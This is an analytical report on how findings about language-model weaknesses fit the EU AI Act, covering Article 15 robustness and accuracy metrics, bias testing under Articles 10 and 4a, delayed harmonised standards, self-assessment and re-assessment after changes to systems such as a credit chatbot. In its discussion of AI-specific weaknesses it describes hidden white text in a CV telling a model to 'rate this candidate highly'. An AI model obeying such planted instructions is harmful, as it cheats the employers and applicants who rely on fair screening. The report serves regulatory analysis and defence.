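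Those who disagree over bias are partly addressing different questions. The internal correction by Karvonen and Marks suggests that a particular gap between groups can be temporary, but better training would not settle which measure of fairness to choose.

Researchers are similarly split over the benchmarks themselves. Eriksson and colleagues see no reason why AI could not have the kind of safety assurances that cars, aircraft and medicines have. Desai and colleagues suspect that some safety concepts have several dimensions. If so, researchers could improve each test but could not expect a single score to cover "bias".

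### Where the kinds of evidence agree and clash

When results conflict, those from the finished product and its real users should normally outweigh those from the model alone. The exception is records from deployed systems when nobody knows how many cases went unreported.

| Subject | Agreement | Clash |
|---|---|---|
| Factual errors | System cards, laboratory tests and the expert report all show progress | Some of the most accurate models still guess often when they do not know, and proofs differ on whether error is avoidable |
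| Robustness and consistency | Laboratory tests and user trials both find different answers to nearly the same input | System cards show fast progress against attacks, while laboratory tests show slow progress in consistency |
| Explanations | System cards and experiments both find that written reasoning can omit what mattered | Radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasoning |
| Bias | Experiments and proofs both show that the result depends on the measure | Models do almost perfectly on question-and-answer tests but show gaps when they score CVs, and the gaps differ in direction |
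| Human oversight | Trials and court records both show professionals missing errors | In Kenya, clinical officers rejected or only partly followed much good advice |

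## How the findings reach the law through standards and assessment

Suppose a provider finds that a change of layout alters 6% of its CV tool's decisions. The AI Act does not settle whether 6% is too much, because Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. European technical standards should eventually define such terms more concretely. The provider then usually judges for itself whether its tool meets the standards.

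### From an open word to a presumption

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by having legislators set the essential requirements and standards bodies work out the technical details. The European Commission described the steps in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard from one or more of three private bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, and a committee of experts drafts it. The Commission then checks the draft against the law and its request. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal.

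From then on, a provider that follows the standard has a presumption of conformity, so an authority that objects to the system must show what is wrong with it. As the European Commission notes in its request for the AI standards, the presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, so following a standard on logging does not create a presumption that the provider has met the requirements on bias.

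Standards are voluntary, but a provider that uses its own method has to persuade the authority that 6% is low enough, and most firms would rather cite a published procedure. Researchers who want providers to run paraphrase or counterfactual tests therefore have good reason to get those tests into a standard.

### What Article 15 demands

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the wording of Article 15 with how computer scientists use the same terms.

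They conclude that Article 15 leaves the choice of accuracy metric to the provider. That choice also affects robustness scores, which usually compare accuracy before and after a change. Suppose 50 of 1,000 applicants are qualified, and a tool reads their CVs in two layouts:

| | Usual layout | New layout |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants selected | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 20 of 950 | 10 of 950 |
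| Correct decisions overall | 97% | 96% |

The tool's overall accuracy falls by only one percentage point, so a provider that reports that metric can call it robust, even though the share of qualified applicants the tool finds falls from 80% to 40%. Nolte and colleagues want standards to guide the choice of metric, since a provider could otherwise pick whichever one makes its product look best.

The required level of robustness is unclear too. Article 15 first requires an "appropriate" level, then requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Nolte and colleagues read the second phrase as defining the first. Two other provisions temper that strict wording. Article 8 refers to the state of the art, and Article 9 accepts some remaining risk and allows providers to balance the requirements against each other.

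Averaging repeated runs shows where the balance might lie. If a loan score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4.5 points, the average of n independent runs varies by:

4.5 / √n

Nine runs reduce the variation to 1.5 points, and 900 reduce it to 0.15. Few authorities would demand 900 runs, but a bank's vendor that runs the model only once to save money would struggle to argue that its system is as resilient as possible.

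Nolte and colleagues offer some support for reading "consistent" performance as accuracy that stays steady. Machine learning researchers often measure variability by a metric's variance over time, and low variance could count as consistent. An applicant whose own result changes between runs would have a better argument under the clause on inconsistencies.

Nolte and colleagues distinguish robustness, which covers unintended problems such as an unusual CV layout, from cybersecurity, which covers deliberate attacks such as an instruction to the model hidden in white text. The standard for attacks is slightly lower, since systems need only be "resilient" to them, presumably because a provider has less control over what attackers do. Under the July 2026 amendments, a system that satisfies the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting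 the cybersecurity requirement.

Article 15 treats weaknesses specific to AI separately. Nolte and colleagues propose identifying them by asking whether the weakness would disappear if fixed rules written by people replaced the model. For example, hidden text in a CV that says "rate this candidate highly" exploits an AI-specific weakness, because it works only on a model that follows instructions. A hidden list of fashionable keywords could also fool a rule-based keyword filter, so the weakness it exploits is not specific to AI.

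The article's rule on feedback loops concerns systems that keep learning after release. Suppose a CV tool learns from the performance of the people an employer hires. If it rarely recommends career changers, it gets little data on how well they perform, so an early mistake about them becomes permanent. An LLM with fixed parameters falls outside this rule, but applicants can still adapt to it. Once they discover that the tool favours CVs containing the word "led", they will all use it, and the word will stop distinguishing good candidates from bad ones. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider may still have to deal with such a loop, because it lowers accuracy.

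Finally, they read Article 15 as requiring a separate assessment of each component, including the model, with the results then combined into an overall one. This helps locate faults. But fair components can still make an unfair system, so a provider also needs to test the whole system.

### Looking for bias under Articles 10 and 4a

Under Article 10, providers must look for and counter bias in the data they use for training, validation and testing. As far as possible, these data must also be free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

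For systems developed without training a model, only the testing data have to meet these criteria. It is uncertain whether this category includes a CV tool whose provider only writes instructions for somebody else's LLM, since the provider has not trained a model but the tool depends on one. If the full rule applies, the provider is responsible for training text that it has never seen. Article 25 partly addresses this problem by requiring the provider and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. The European Union's amending regulation of July 2026 keeps this requirement.

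A provider can at least control its test data, but comparing error rates between ethnic groups requires knowing who belongs to which group. Data protection law restricts the use of such "special categories" of personal data, which also include religion, health and sexual orientation. The amendments moved the exception for bias testing from Article 10 into a new Article 4a and widened it. Providers of high-risk systems may use such data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias, on these conditions:

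- other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- technical limits prevent reuse, and the provider applies up-to-date security and privacy measures
- only authorised people have access, and the provider documents it
- no other party receives or sees the data
- the provider deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
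- its records explain why it needed the data

Because of the first condition, whether a provider can invoke Article 4a depends partly on which test it runs. A provider that only changes the names on invented CVs does not need to know any real person's ethnicity, so it normally cannot invoke the exception. The exception is most useful when a provider compares how often a tool rejects qualified people from different groups, because that test needs real applicants and real results.

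The ban on sharing complicates the most practical way of finding small gaps, which is for a vendor to combine the records of many employers. If an employer may not pass applicants' ethnicity to the vendor, it could count the applicants and interviews in each group and send only the totals. This should work for large groups, but if only one Roma person applied in a given month, even a total could reveal whether she got an interview.

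Deleting the sensitive data can also make later testing harder. When the LLM's developer releases a new version, the provider may have to collect the data again to check whether a corrected bias has returned.

Employers and other deployers may now use the exception too, as may providers of systems and models that are not high-risk. The Commission had proposed that the processing need only be "necessary", but the Council and Parliament raised the test to "strictly necessary", according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary. The stricter test protects applicants' privacy, but a cautious employer may conclude that it is safer not to test for bias, especially as Article 4a does not require deployers to do so. Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to look for bias from December 2027, and they can start now because the exception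 already applies.

### The standards so far

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the AI standards in May 2023. According to the European Parliament, the two bodies missed the April 2025 deadline and then an extended deadline of August 2025. In October 2025, they adopted what they called exceptional measures, aiming to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a standard could skip the final vote if the public consultation went well.

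By early December 2026, providers could rely on only one harmonised standard, EN 18286, which covers quality management. The table below draws on Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authority, and on later announcements. "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Subject | Article | Standard | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228 | Draft |
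| Data quality | 10 | prEN 18284 | Draft |
| Bias | 10 | prEN 18283 | Open for public comment since October 2026 |
| Logging | 12 | prEN 18229-1 | Draft |
| Transparency | 13 | prEN 18229-2 | Draft |
| Human oversight | 14 | prEN 18229-3 | Draft |
| Accuracy | 15 | EN 18229-4 (planned) | Project began in August 2026 |
| Robustness | 15 | EN 18229-5 (planned) | Project began in August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282 | Draft |
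| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 | Cited in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026 |

EN 18286 addresses Article 17, which concerns how a provider organises its work, such as who is responsible for testing and how it handles complaints. A provider can follow the standard fully and still sell a tool that discriminates. No provider yet has a presumption of conformity with Articles 9 to 15, which contain the requirements on the system itself.

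A buyer cannot rely on a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, a similar-sounding international standard, as evidence that a product complies with the Act. The European Commission examined that standard and rejected it as a basis for meeting Article 17 because it is based on a different idea of risk and has a different overall aim.

The accuracy and robustness projects are the newest in the table, although researchers have documented these weaknesses of LLMs for years. The German standards institute DIN gives 4 August 2026 as the start of the accuracy part on its project page *AI trustworthiness framework*, and gives the same date for robustness. That left the committee 16 months before the rules for hiring and credit systems apply.

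The list also shows which draft deals with language. prEN 18281 covers the evaluation of computer vision, so it will not help the provider of a tool that processes CVs. The corresponding work on language is ISO/IEC 23282, an international project that is also unfinished. Even once complete, it will give European providers a presumption of conformity only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission cites it.

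### The bias profile

The fullest public description of the draft bias standard is by Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*. According to Napolitano, prEN 18283 acknowledges that a provider cannot optimise every fairness metric at once, which agrees with the fairness theorems. It does not choose a metric for everyone. Instead, the provider must:

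- identify the groups at risk, starting with the grounds of discrimination listed in Article 21 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights
- choose a metric for each risk and justify the choice
- fix its error tolerances before testing

These choices form a "bias profile", which becomes part of the technical documentation, though the official summary of the standard, StandICT.eu's *AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias in AI systems*, does not use that term. The summary covers bias from an algorithm's design as well as bias in the data, so the standard should reach further than a literal reading of Article 10 might suggest.

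Napolitano also reports that the provider has to show that a system is acceptable, instead of presuming so until somebody proves otherwise. This could matter more than the choice of metric. Suppose a provider sets a tolerance of two percentage points for the gap between the shares of men and women that its tool selects. It tests 1,000 of each, and the tool selects 20% of the men and 19% of the women. The margin of error for the gap is:

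1.96 × √(0.20 × 0.80/1,000 + 0.19 × 0.81/1,000) ≈ 3.5 points

The true gap could therefore plausibly lie between 2.5 points in favour of women and 4.5 points in favour of men. The tool passes if the provider only has to check for a statistically significant difference, and a smaller test would have made passing even easier. If the provider instead has to show that the gap is within two points, the tool fails, and with the same selection rates it would need about 12,000 applicants of each sex to pass. The second rule gives providers a reason to run large tests. The draft's practical effect will depend on the statistical method that the final version prescribes.

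The provider still chooses the tolerance. Nothing in Napolitano's account would stop a provider from setting it at ten points and writing a justification, although an authority could reject it. The draft requires providers to test the data and the outputs but only recommends testing real-world outcomes, so a provider could comply without finding out whether recruiters who use the tool interview fewer women.

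### Who assesses the system

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. For nearly all Annex III uses, including hiring, credit and education, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and registers the system.

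According to the European Union's amending regulation, biometric systems are the only Annex III systems currently subject to outside assessment. A provider that fully applies harmonised standards can choose to assess its own biometric system instead, but this option is unavailable while the standards are missing.

Regulated products such as medical devices follow the procedure in their own legislation, often with a *notified body*, a private organisation authorised by a government to assess products. The amendments let existing notified bodies assess AI systems under certain conditions for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the high-risk rules apply to products, so bodies that want to continue need a proper designation in time. A product that contains high-risk AI does not always need outside assessment. If the product law lets a manufacturer rely on harmonised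 standards instead of a notified body, the manufacturer still has that choice.

The case for self-assessment is reasonable, since the provider knows the system best and an outside assessor would need people who understand both LLMs and recruitment. But under self-assessment, the provider of a hiring tool would choose the fairness metric, set the tolerance, run the test and decide whether the result is good enough. An authority might not examine the documentation until someone complains.

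Napolitano's example of targeted job advertising, which does not involve an LLM, shows that uncovering discrimination can depend on someone outside the company. The campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook showed advertisements for preschool teachers in France to women 93% of the time, and advertisements for mechanics to women 6% of the time. The French equality regulator found in October 2025 that this was discriminatory, as the Dutch human rights institute had in February. Meta rejected the French decision, arguing that its algorithm only tries to reach the people most interested in an advertisement. A bias profile would not have alerted the women affected, because only the provider and the authorities see it.

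Similar hiring tools may have different supervisors after sale, depending on who built the underlying LLM. If one company or corporate group develops both the LLM and the tool, the European Commission's AI Office supervises the tool. If an independent firm builds the tool on another company's LLM, a national authority supervises it.

### Who should write the rules

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the drafting of AI standards. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, consultants' clients, and the committees' minutes and working papers. It relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction*, the Court treated harmonised standards as part of EU law, and in *Public.Resource.Org* it held that the public interest required the Commission to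 disclose such standards.

The European Commission replied that standards become part of EU law only when it cites them, so it sees no overriding public interest in releasing drafts and minutes. It says it must refuse access because disclosure would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. It does not hold information on the experts' affiliations, and the bodies' code of conduct limits what participants may reveal about who said what or whom the speaker works for.

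This position makes legal sense but leaves a practical problem, because the committee makes its main choices before the Commission cites a standard. The public can comment on a finished draft, but if the standard skips the final vote, CEN and CENELEC will address those comments only in its next version. If the bias standard takes this route, objections submitted this winter may not affect the version that providers use in 2027.

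On industry's influence, the Commission cites a committee survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the members. The figure weakens the claim that companies fill most of the seats, but it does not show who writes the text or attends every meeting. It also does not show whether an "independent" expert has industry clients, which is what the complainant wanted to know.

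Expert committees can settle details that Parliament could hardly specify, such as how many paraphrases a robustness test needs, and the firms that will have to run the test know what is feasible. The EU also funds representatives of consumer groups, small businesses, trade unions and environmental organisations to take part. The European Trade Union Confederation receives about €366,000 a year for this, but that has to cover all its standards work, not only AI. The Commission also reviews the drafts. In February 2025, about a dozen officials went through all of them and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

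The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) summarises a decision of 25 November in which the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration. She accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. But she encouraged it to use its influence to make their procedures more open, and made several suggestions. The title of the Ombudsman's press release two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), is less favourable to the Commission and could give the impression that the complainant had won.

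More openness would help outsiders see why the committee chose a test, but the draft bias standard would still leave each provider to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. The Commission may object to this when it reviews the final text. Its checklist requires a standard to contain reproducible tests and to be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A provider that has to justify its metric is not choosing arbitrarily, but two providers could still test the same tool and reach opposite conclusions.

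If the Commission rejects a standard, Article 41 allows it to write its own "common specifications". The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and preferred to fill gaps with guidance. Guidance can help providers understand the law, but it does not create a presumption of conformity.

### Korea and the United States

South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026, though the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes fines. The Act's category of "high-impact" AI includes hiring and loan decisions. Operators of such systems must manage risks, provide for human supervision, keep documents, and explain the results and main criteria as far as this is technically feasible. They should try to obtain outside certification beforehand but are not required to. Like the EU, Korea therefore relies mainly on companies to produce and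 judge their own evidence, and the Act's duty to explain is limited by what current methods can do.

The United States has no comparable general law, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before sale. The manufacturer submits evidence about a particular product and its intended use, and the agency's own staff decide whether the evidence is sufficient. A manufacturer can also ask the FDA to approve a plan for future changes, and later updates to the model that stay within the plan do not need a new review.

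Some software for doctors falls outside FDA review. One condition for this is that doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely mainly on the software. This gives an LLM's stated reasons legal importance they may not deserve, because they can differ from what caused the output.

At least one LLM product has passed an outside assessment in Europe. In 2025, the German company behind Prof. Valmed, an assistant that answers doctors' questions from medical sources, announced that the product had been certified as a class IIb medical device, a class that requires assessment by a notified body. The certificate shows that an LLM product with a narrow purpose can pass a demanding product review. But because it was issued under the medical-device rules, it does not establish that the product would meet Articles 10 and 15 of the AI Act.

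## Where the requirements fit language models badly, and proposed repairs

Suppose a chatbot advises customers on credit, using passages retrieved from a document index. The system passes its conformity assessment. Three weeks later, the provider rebuilds the index with updated documents, and the hallucination rate rises from 4% to 9%. Nobody reassesses the system, because the model's parameters have not changed.

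In *Governance-as-Code*, Paul and Nandy (2026) use this example to argue that the AI Act's requirements suit older kinds of software better than LLMs. The example's figures are illustrative, but they also examined a real advisory chatbot that answers 12,000 questions a day. Three index rebuilds in six weeks raised its hallucination rate on a fixed set of 500 questions from 3.2% to 7.1%, a larger rise than chance would normally produce. If customers' questions resembled the test questions, the rebuilds led to about 470 more false answers a day.

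### When a change calls for a new assessment

A change counts as a substantial modification if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. Paul and Nandy assume that rebuilding an index doesn't qualify because it leaves the model's parameters alone. *Recital 128*, in the Act's preamble, makes that doubtful. Its test is whether a change "may affect the compliance" of the system, and one example it gives is a change of operating system, which doesn't alter the parameters either. A rebuild that more than doubles the error rate could well qualify.

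The provider has two better defences. It can argue that a 9% error rate is still "appropriate", so the system still complies, or that it planned the rebuilds. An authority should not accept the second defence if the plan was only to update the documents every week, because such a plan sets no limit on errors that an assessor could check. If the plan also required an error rate below 5%, an assessor could check it, but the rebuilt chatbot would have breached it.

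Even if the rebuild is not a substantial modification, Article 9 requires continuous risk management and Article 72 requires monitoring after sale, so a provider that fails to notice such a rise has probably already broken the law. But neither article specifies how much change should prompt a new check. The standards body ETSI has published a method for continuous auditing, but Paul and Nandy point out that it is not a harmonised standard and contains no triggers specific to LLMs.

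Hiring tools raise the same question. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE in a series that Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported, imagines a retailer with a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. If the retailer starts using it to choose employees for promotion and adds video analysis, it has probably made a substantial modification. Four smaller changes are harder to classify:

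- The retailer uses the tool for all its vacancies.
- It retrains the tool on the past year's applications.
- It lowers the cut-off score in the vendor's settings.
- The vendor replaces the underlying LLM with a newer version that is significantly more or less accurate.

Schnurr notes that providers can strategically choose how broadly to define the original assessment. A provider that describes many future changes in advance will need fewer new assessments. This is reasonable if the provider has tested those changes, but it also rewards vague plans. The Commission was still writing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

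### Answers without a fixed form

The real chatbot ran at a temperature of 0.7, and its provider did not log the setting for each request. Two customers could ask the same question and get contradictory advice, and nobody could later work out why. Paul and Nandy treat this as a problem of data governance under Article 10. It fits better under Article 12, on logging, and Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, because good data cannot make random sampling repeatable. Logs help an investigator explain a contradiction, although they don't make the answers consistent.

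Accuracy is harder to define for a chatbot that gives advice than for a filter. An answer about combining several debts may contain ten statements. If 1% of statements are false and the errors are independent, nearly 10% of such answers contain at least one false statement. The provider could therefore describe the chatbot as either 99% or 90% accurate, and a customer who acts on the whole answer would care more about the second figure.

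The choice of test questions matters just as much. Paul and Nandy also studied a system that writes marketing texts, which is not high-risk. Its safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of 150 claims that were technically true but misleading. An AI credit adviser could fail in the same way by quoting a correct interest rate and omitting the fee.

Tone is harder still. Paul and Nandy keep a customer's question the same, vary what it implies about the customer, and measure eight features of the answer, including how cautious it is, how firmly it recommends something and how many figures it offers. In 500 queries to the real chatbot, three of the eight differed significantly between groups, most strongly how far the answers stressed risk over opportunity and how directive they were.

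This result does not establish unfair treatment. The method varies income as well as age, gender and region, and good credit advice should differ between someone who earns €15,000 and someone who earns €150,000. The paper does not report results for each attribute separately. A provider that wants to use this method to detect discrimination should keep the customer's finances constant and change only characteristics that should not matter. Article 10 mainly regulates data, so the provider would still have to show how a gap in tone relates to the article.

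### Oversight at machine speed and unplanned uses

A person cannot approve 12,000 answers a day before customers read them. The chatbot's team checked 50 a day, or 0.4%. Paul and Nandy call this far too few to detect a five-point drop in quality with 95% confidence. Whether it is too few depends on whether "detect" means finding a bad answer or measuring how common they are. If 5% of answers are bad, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of containing at least one, but gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The more serious problem is that the reviewer finds the bad answer after the customer has received it.

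They propose matching the level of review to the action. The system must wait for approval before doing anything irreversible, a person reviews moderately risky actions within a set time, and staff check a sample of the rest. This seems compatible with Article 14, which requires measures proportionate to the risk but not human approval of every output. However, in trials, doctors and recruiters missed errors even when they reviewed each case, so a provider still has to test whether its reviewers catch them.

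Article 9 covers known and reasonably foreseeable risks. The real chatbot's register listed 14 risks, but none concerned its ability to reason through several steps of regulation, which it had acquired in additional training. Paul and Nandy argue that developers cannot always predict such abilities. That may be true before training, but this provider could have tested for the ability afterwards, so its incomplete register is weak evidence of a fault in the law.

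Unplanned uses by customers and staff cause more difficulty. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all employees a general assistant, and some human resources staff use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates. It is unclear whether the company has become the provider of a high-risk system. If the assistant can act through the company's software, it might contribute to ranking candidates without anyone asking it to. Article 25 makes whoever changes a system's purpose responsible, but in that case it may be impossible to identify who changed it.

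### What the model's supplier owes

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to provide documentation to firms that build on it. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations and enable those firms to comply with the Act. The developer must also publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless the model poses "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models, but they must still publish the training summary.

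The vendor still has to document the data it controls. For the real chatbot, this data included 42,000 training examples from experts, and the firm could trace the source of only 67% of them. The rest came from a contractor with no documented quality process, a gap that information from the LLM's developer would not have filled.

The European Commission's *Article 25* covers what happens when responsibility changes hands. A firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or turns another system to a high-risk use. The previous provider is no longer the provider of that system but has to help its successor. The July 2026 amendments specify that this help includes, where relevant:

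- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
- information about "known limitations and failure modes"
- targeted technical access, for example for testing

This is the Act's most explicit duty to tell another company about a product's weaknesses, but it has a large exception for original providers that have clearly specified that nobody may change their systems into high-risk ones. It also covers only AI systems, such as a chat assistant, and not the models they run on. A vendor that builds directly on a model has to rely on Article 53 and on the written agreement with its supplier that Article 25 also requires.

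The rule on written agreements does not exempt suppliers who exclude high-risk uses. In a companion paper from the same series, *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, Schnurr (2026) proposes exempting them unless they knew of the high-risk use and accepted it. He argues that without this exemption, suppliers might receive an overwhelming number of requests or stop serving high-risk sectors. The proposal also suits the large suppliers who support the series. If every leading developer excluded high-risk uses, vendors would have to find another model or leave the market.

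The harm from a supplier withholding information depends on what it withholds. A provider can measure the accuracy of its finished product without the supplier's test results, but it can't reconstruct the training data or read logs on the supplier's servers, and it may not find a security flaw that the supplier already knows about. Schnurr suggests that a regulator or a trusted third party could inspect the most sensitive material. Contracts could arrange the third-party inspection, but Article 25 frames the supplier's duty as one owed to the provider, so Schnurr thinks guidance would be needed before a supplier could satisfy it by informing a regulator.

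Many vendors also have no contract with the LLM's developer because they access the model through a cloud company. Schnurr proposes that each company pass information to the next, which avoids hundreds of separate contracts. But if a warning gets lost on the way, the vendor may not know it existed.

A supplier that replaces the model creates a more urgent problem. Article 53 requires up-to-date documentation, but neither article sets a notice period. If the supplier withdraws the old version before the vendor has tested the new one, the vendor must either sell an untested system or switch its product off. The written agreement should specify the model version, require notice of changes and keep the old version available long enough for testing. A small vendor may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. The Commission's AI Office may recommend standard contracts, but they would be voluntary.

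### Who chooses the numbers

Paul and Nandy want providers to replace words such as "appropriate" with declared numbers. Their rule for robustness is:

threshold = max(floor, baseline − δ)

The baseline is the performance the provider claimed in its technical documentation, δ is the largest drop the provider declares acceptable, and the floor is a minimum for the field. The provider records all three and gives its reasons.

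The same rule can be applied to the credit chatbot, whose share of answers free of hallucinations fell from 96% to 91%. With a floor of 90% and a δ of two points, the threshold is 94%, so the rebuilt chatbot fails. With a δ of five points, the threshold is 91% and it passes. It would also pass with a δ of two points if the provider had initially claimed only 92%.

An authority can challenge a recorded number much more easily than a vague assurance that performance is appropriate, and recording one takes the provider little effort. But with a cautious claim and a generous δ, almost any system will pass unless the floor is demanding, and the provider should not set the floor itself. Paul and Nandy suggest taking it from a published benchmark or, once available, a harmonised standard. However, benchmarks often measure something other than the product's task, and the standards on accuracy and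 robustness are unfinished.

Another proposal sets the minimum accuracy according to the use. Schnurr (2025), in *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper supported by Amazon and Microsoft among others, suggests that a system should be at least as accurate as the average person who does the same task, or as the software usually used for it if that is more accurate. Other AI systems would be included in the comparison once their accuracy had become established. A provider whose system falls short could still sell it by proving that its benefits to society outweigh its risks.

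This has the advantage of comparing an LLM with the realistic alternative. A hospital with no specialist on duty at night may benefit from a tool that a specialist would find mediocre. But somebody has to measure how well people perform each task, which is especially hard in hiring.

An average can also hide harm to a minority. Suppose that 90 of 100 applicants trained in the country and ten trained abroad, and that recruiters judge 80% of each group correctly. A tool judges about 84% of the first group and 64% of the second correctly. Its overall accuracy is 82%, so it beats the recruiters on average even though it is much less accurate than they are for applicants who trained abroad. Any limit based on human performance would have to apply to each group as well as to the average, which requires far more data.

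### Testing again when behaviour changes

Paul and Nandy's framework monitors five kinds of change, including new documents, edited instructions and shifts in the answers. Depending on the change, the provider must run automatic tests within four hours, have a person review the risks within 48 hours, or repeat the whole conformity assessment.

The framework detected the chatbot's first index rebuild by comparing a digital fingerprint of the documents with one from the original assessment. Even a corrected comma changes the fingerprint, so it took the 500 test questions to show that the answers had become worse. A sensible rule would run the test whenever the fingerprint changes and use the results to decide whether a new assessment is necessary.

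Automatic checks need not take long. The full set adds about 45 minutes to each release of the chatbot. It also reproduced all eight findings of a 72-hour manual audit in 18 hours, including 14 hours that people spent reviewing the failures it flagged. These results cover only two systems, and the paper does not report the number of false alarms or whether the researchers knew the audit's findings when they wrote the checks.

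False alarms matter if each one can lead to a new assessment. A weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate will produce two or three a year even if nothing has changed, so providers should repeat a failed test before acting on it. They should also compare each version with the one they originally assessed. Otherwise, a chatbot could go from 4% to 9% in five steps of one point, each too small to trigger anything.

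The Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) has also described a way to measure how much a modification changes a model's behaviour, to help decide when a modified general-purpose model counts as a new one. The same idea could help a vendor whose supplier has replaced the LLM, but the size of a change in general behaviour may not predict how seriously it affects credit advice, so the vendor needs to measure the change on its own task.

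A trigger inside one product can also miss the effect of a change on another. Schnurr describes a hospital where one system estimates patients' risk before surgery, and another uses the estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward. The first provider updates its system, making it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system, which its provider tested with the old estimates, may now warn too late. The first provider's check would show an improvement, so the hospital needs someone to test the two systems together.

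### Outside testers and compulsory disclosure

Giving outside testers deeper access to a system would reduce the conflict of interest in self-assessment. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report shows how much unpublished evidence can matter. But for a hiring tool, the most useful access is to the finished product, its instructions and its logs, because a tester who has only the LLM's parameters cannot find out how the vendor's software converts a CV.

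Outside testing costs money and delays updates. If the provider picks and pays the tester, the tester has a reason to be lenient. A public authority could assign testers at random, but it would need enough people who understand both LLMs and the task, and a certificate would still go out of date the next time the system changed. Outside tests are therefore easier to justify for systems that affect many people, or after the provider's own results have raised doubts, than for every small update.

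Compulsory disclosure takes less work because the supplier already has the information. One supplier can tell a thousand vendors about a weakness that each would otherwise have to find alone. Schnurr lists what suppliers might share about accuracy and robustness, including average performance, how much it varies, what makes it worse and how they tested it. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation* discusses a voluntary reference repository for general-purpose models, which could save suppliers from answering the same request repeatedly.

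Publishing security flaws would help attackers, so some of this information has to stay confidential. A duty to disclose only *known* limits also gives suppliers a reason not to look for more. The law could reduce this incentive by requiring a result for each item on a fixed list of tests, with "not tested" as a permitted answer. A vendor that sees "not tested" under "repeated runs of the same case" would at least know that it has to run that test itself.

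### Keeping LLMs out of some decisions

A stricter proposal is to bar LLMs from decisions where a duty cannot be met. Someone who loses a benefit should not get a worse explanation because the authority chose software that nobody can explain. In principle, the Act already imposes such a bar case by case, because a provider may not sell a high-risk system that fails the requirements. A general bar would settle the matter in advance, so individuals would not have to prove that a particular system fell short.

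Schnurr's 2025 paper makes the more limited suggestion that studies of particular fields could identify uses that need models people can interpret directly, such as a short scoring formula. It warns that these models are often less accurate. A lender using one might explain its decisions more clearly but wrongly refuse more borrowers.

A ban on LLMs could also achieve little if a tired official takes over the work, since people are inconsistent too and can't always say what influenced them. The case for a ban is stronger when a workable alternative exists, such as a fixed formula for credit scores, with an LLM used only to read the documents. The law should describe the duty instead of naming the technology, because a ban on "large language models" wouldn't cover a new kind of model with the same weakness and could cover a later LLM that no longer has it.

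### Whether the law asks too much

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, blames the Act for "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems". She regards the July amendments as more cosmetic than real and thinks they only gave the EU more time. The credit chatbot example supports part of her argument, because postponing the requirements to December 2027 does not clarify when a new index requires a new assessment.

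According to the University of Oslo's announcement of her talk on the draft Act (2022), she thought that some requirements were difficult to meet and that innovation could suffer. She also saw loopholes in the conformity assessment and thought that the draft did not properly protect the people whom AI affects. These criticisms can both be true if companies spend their effort on the wrong documents, which burdens them without protecting applicants.

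The requirements call for "appropriate" accuracy, not perfection, and many of the necessary tests are ordinary, so the evidence does not support a general claim that the requirements are impossible to meet. A bank can afford an audit of 72 hours, or 18 with automatic checks, although these hours exclude repairs, quality management and legal advice. The same work is a greater burden for a company with five employees. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the amendments simplify documentation for smaller companies, so they have some practical effect.

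*Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* takes a more moderate view, arguing that the Act regulates some areas too heavily and others too lightly, but that its own tools are enough to correct this. If so, guidelines on substantial modification may help more than another amendment.

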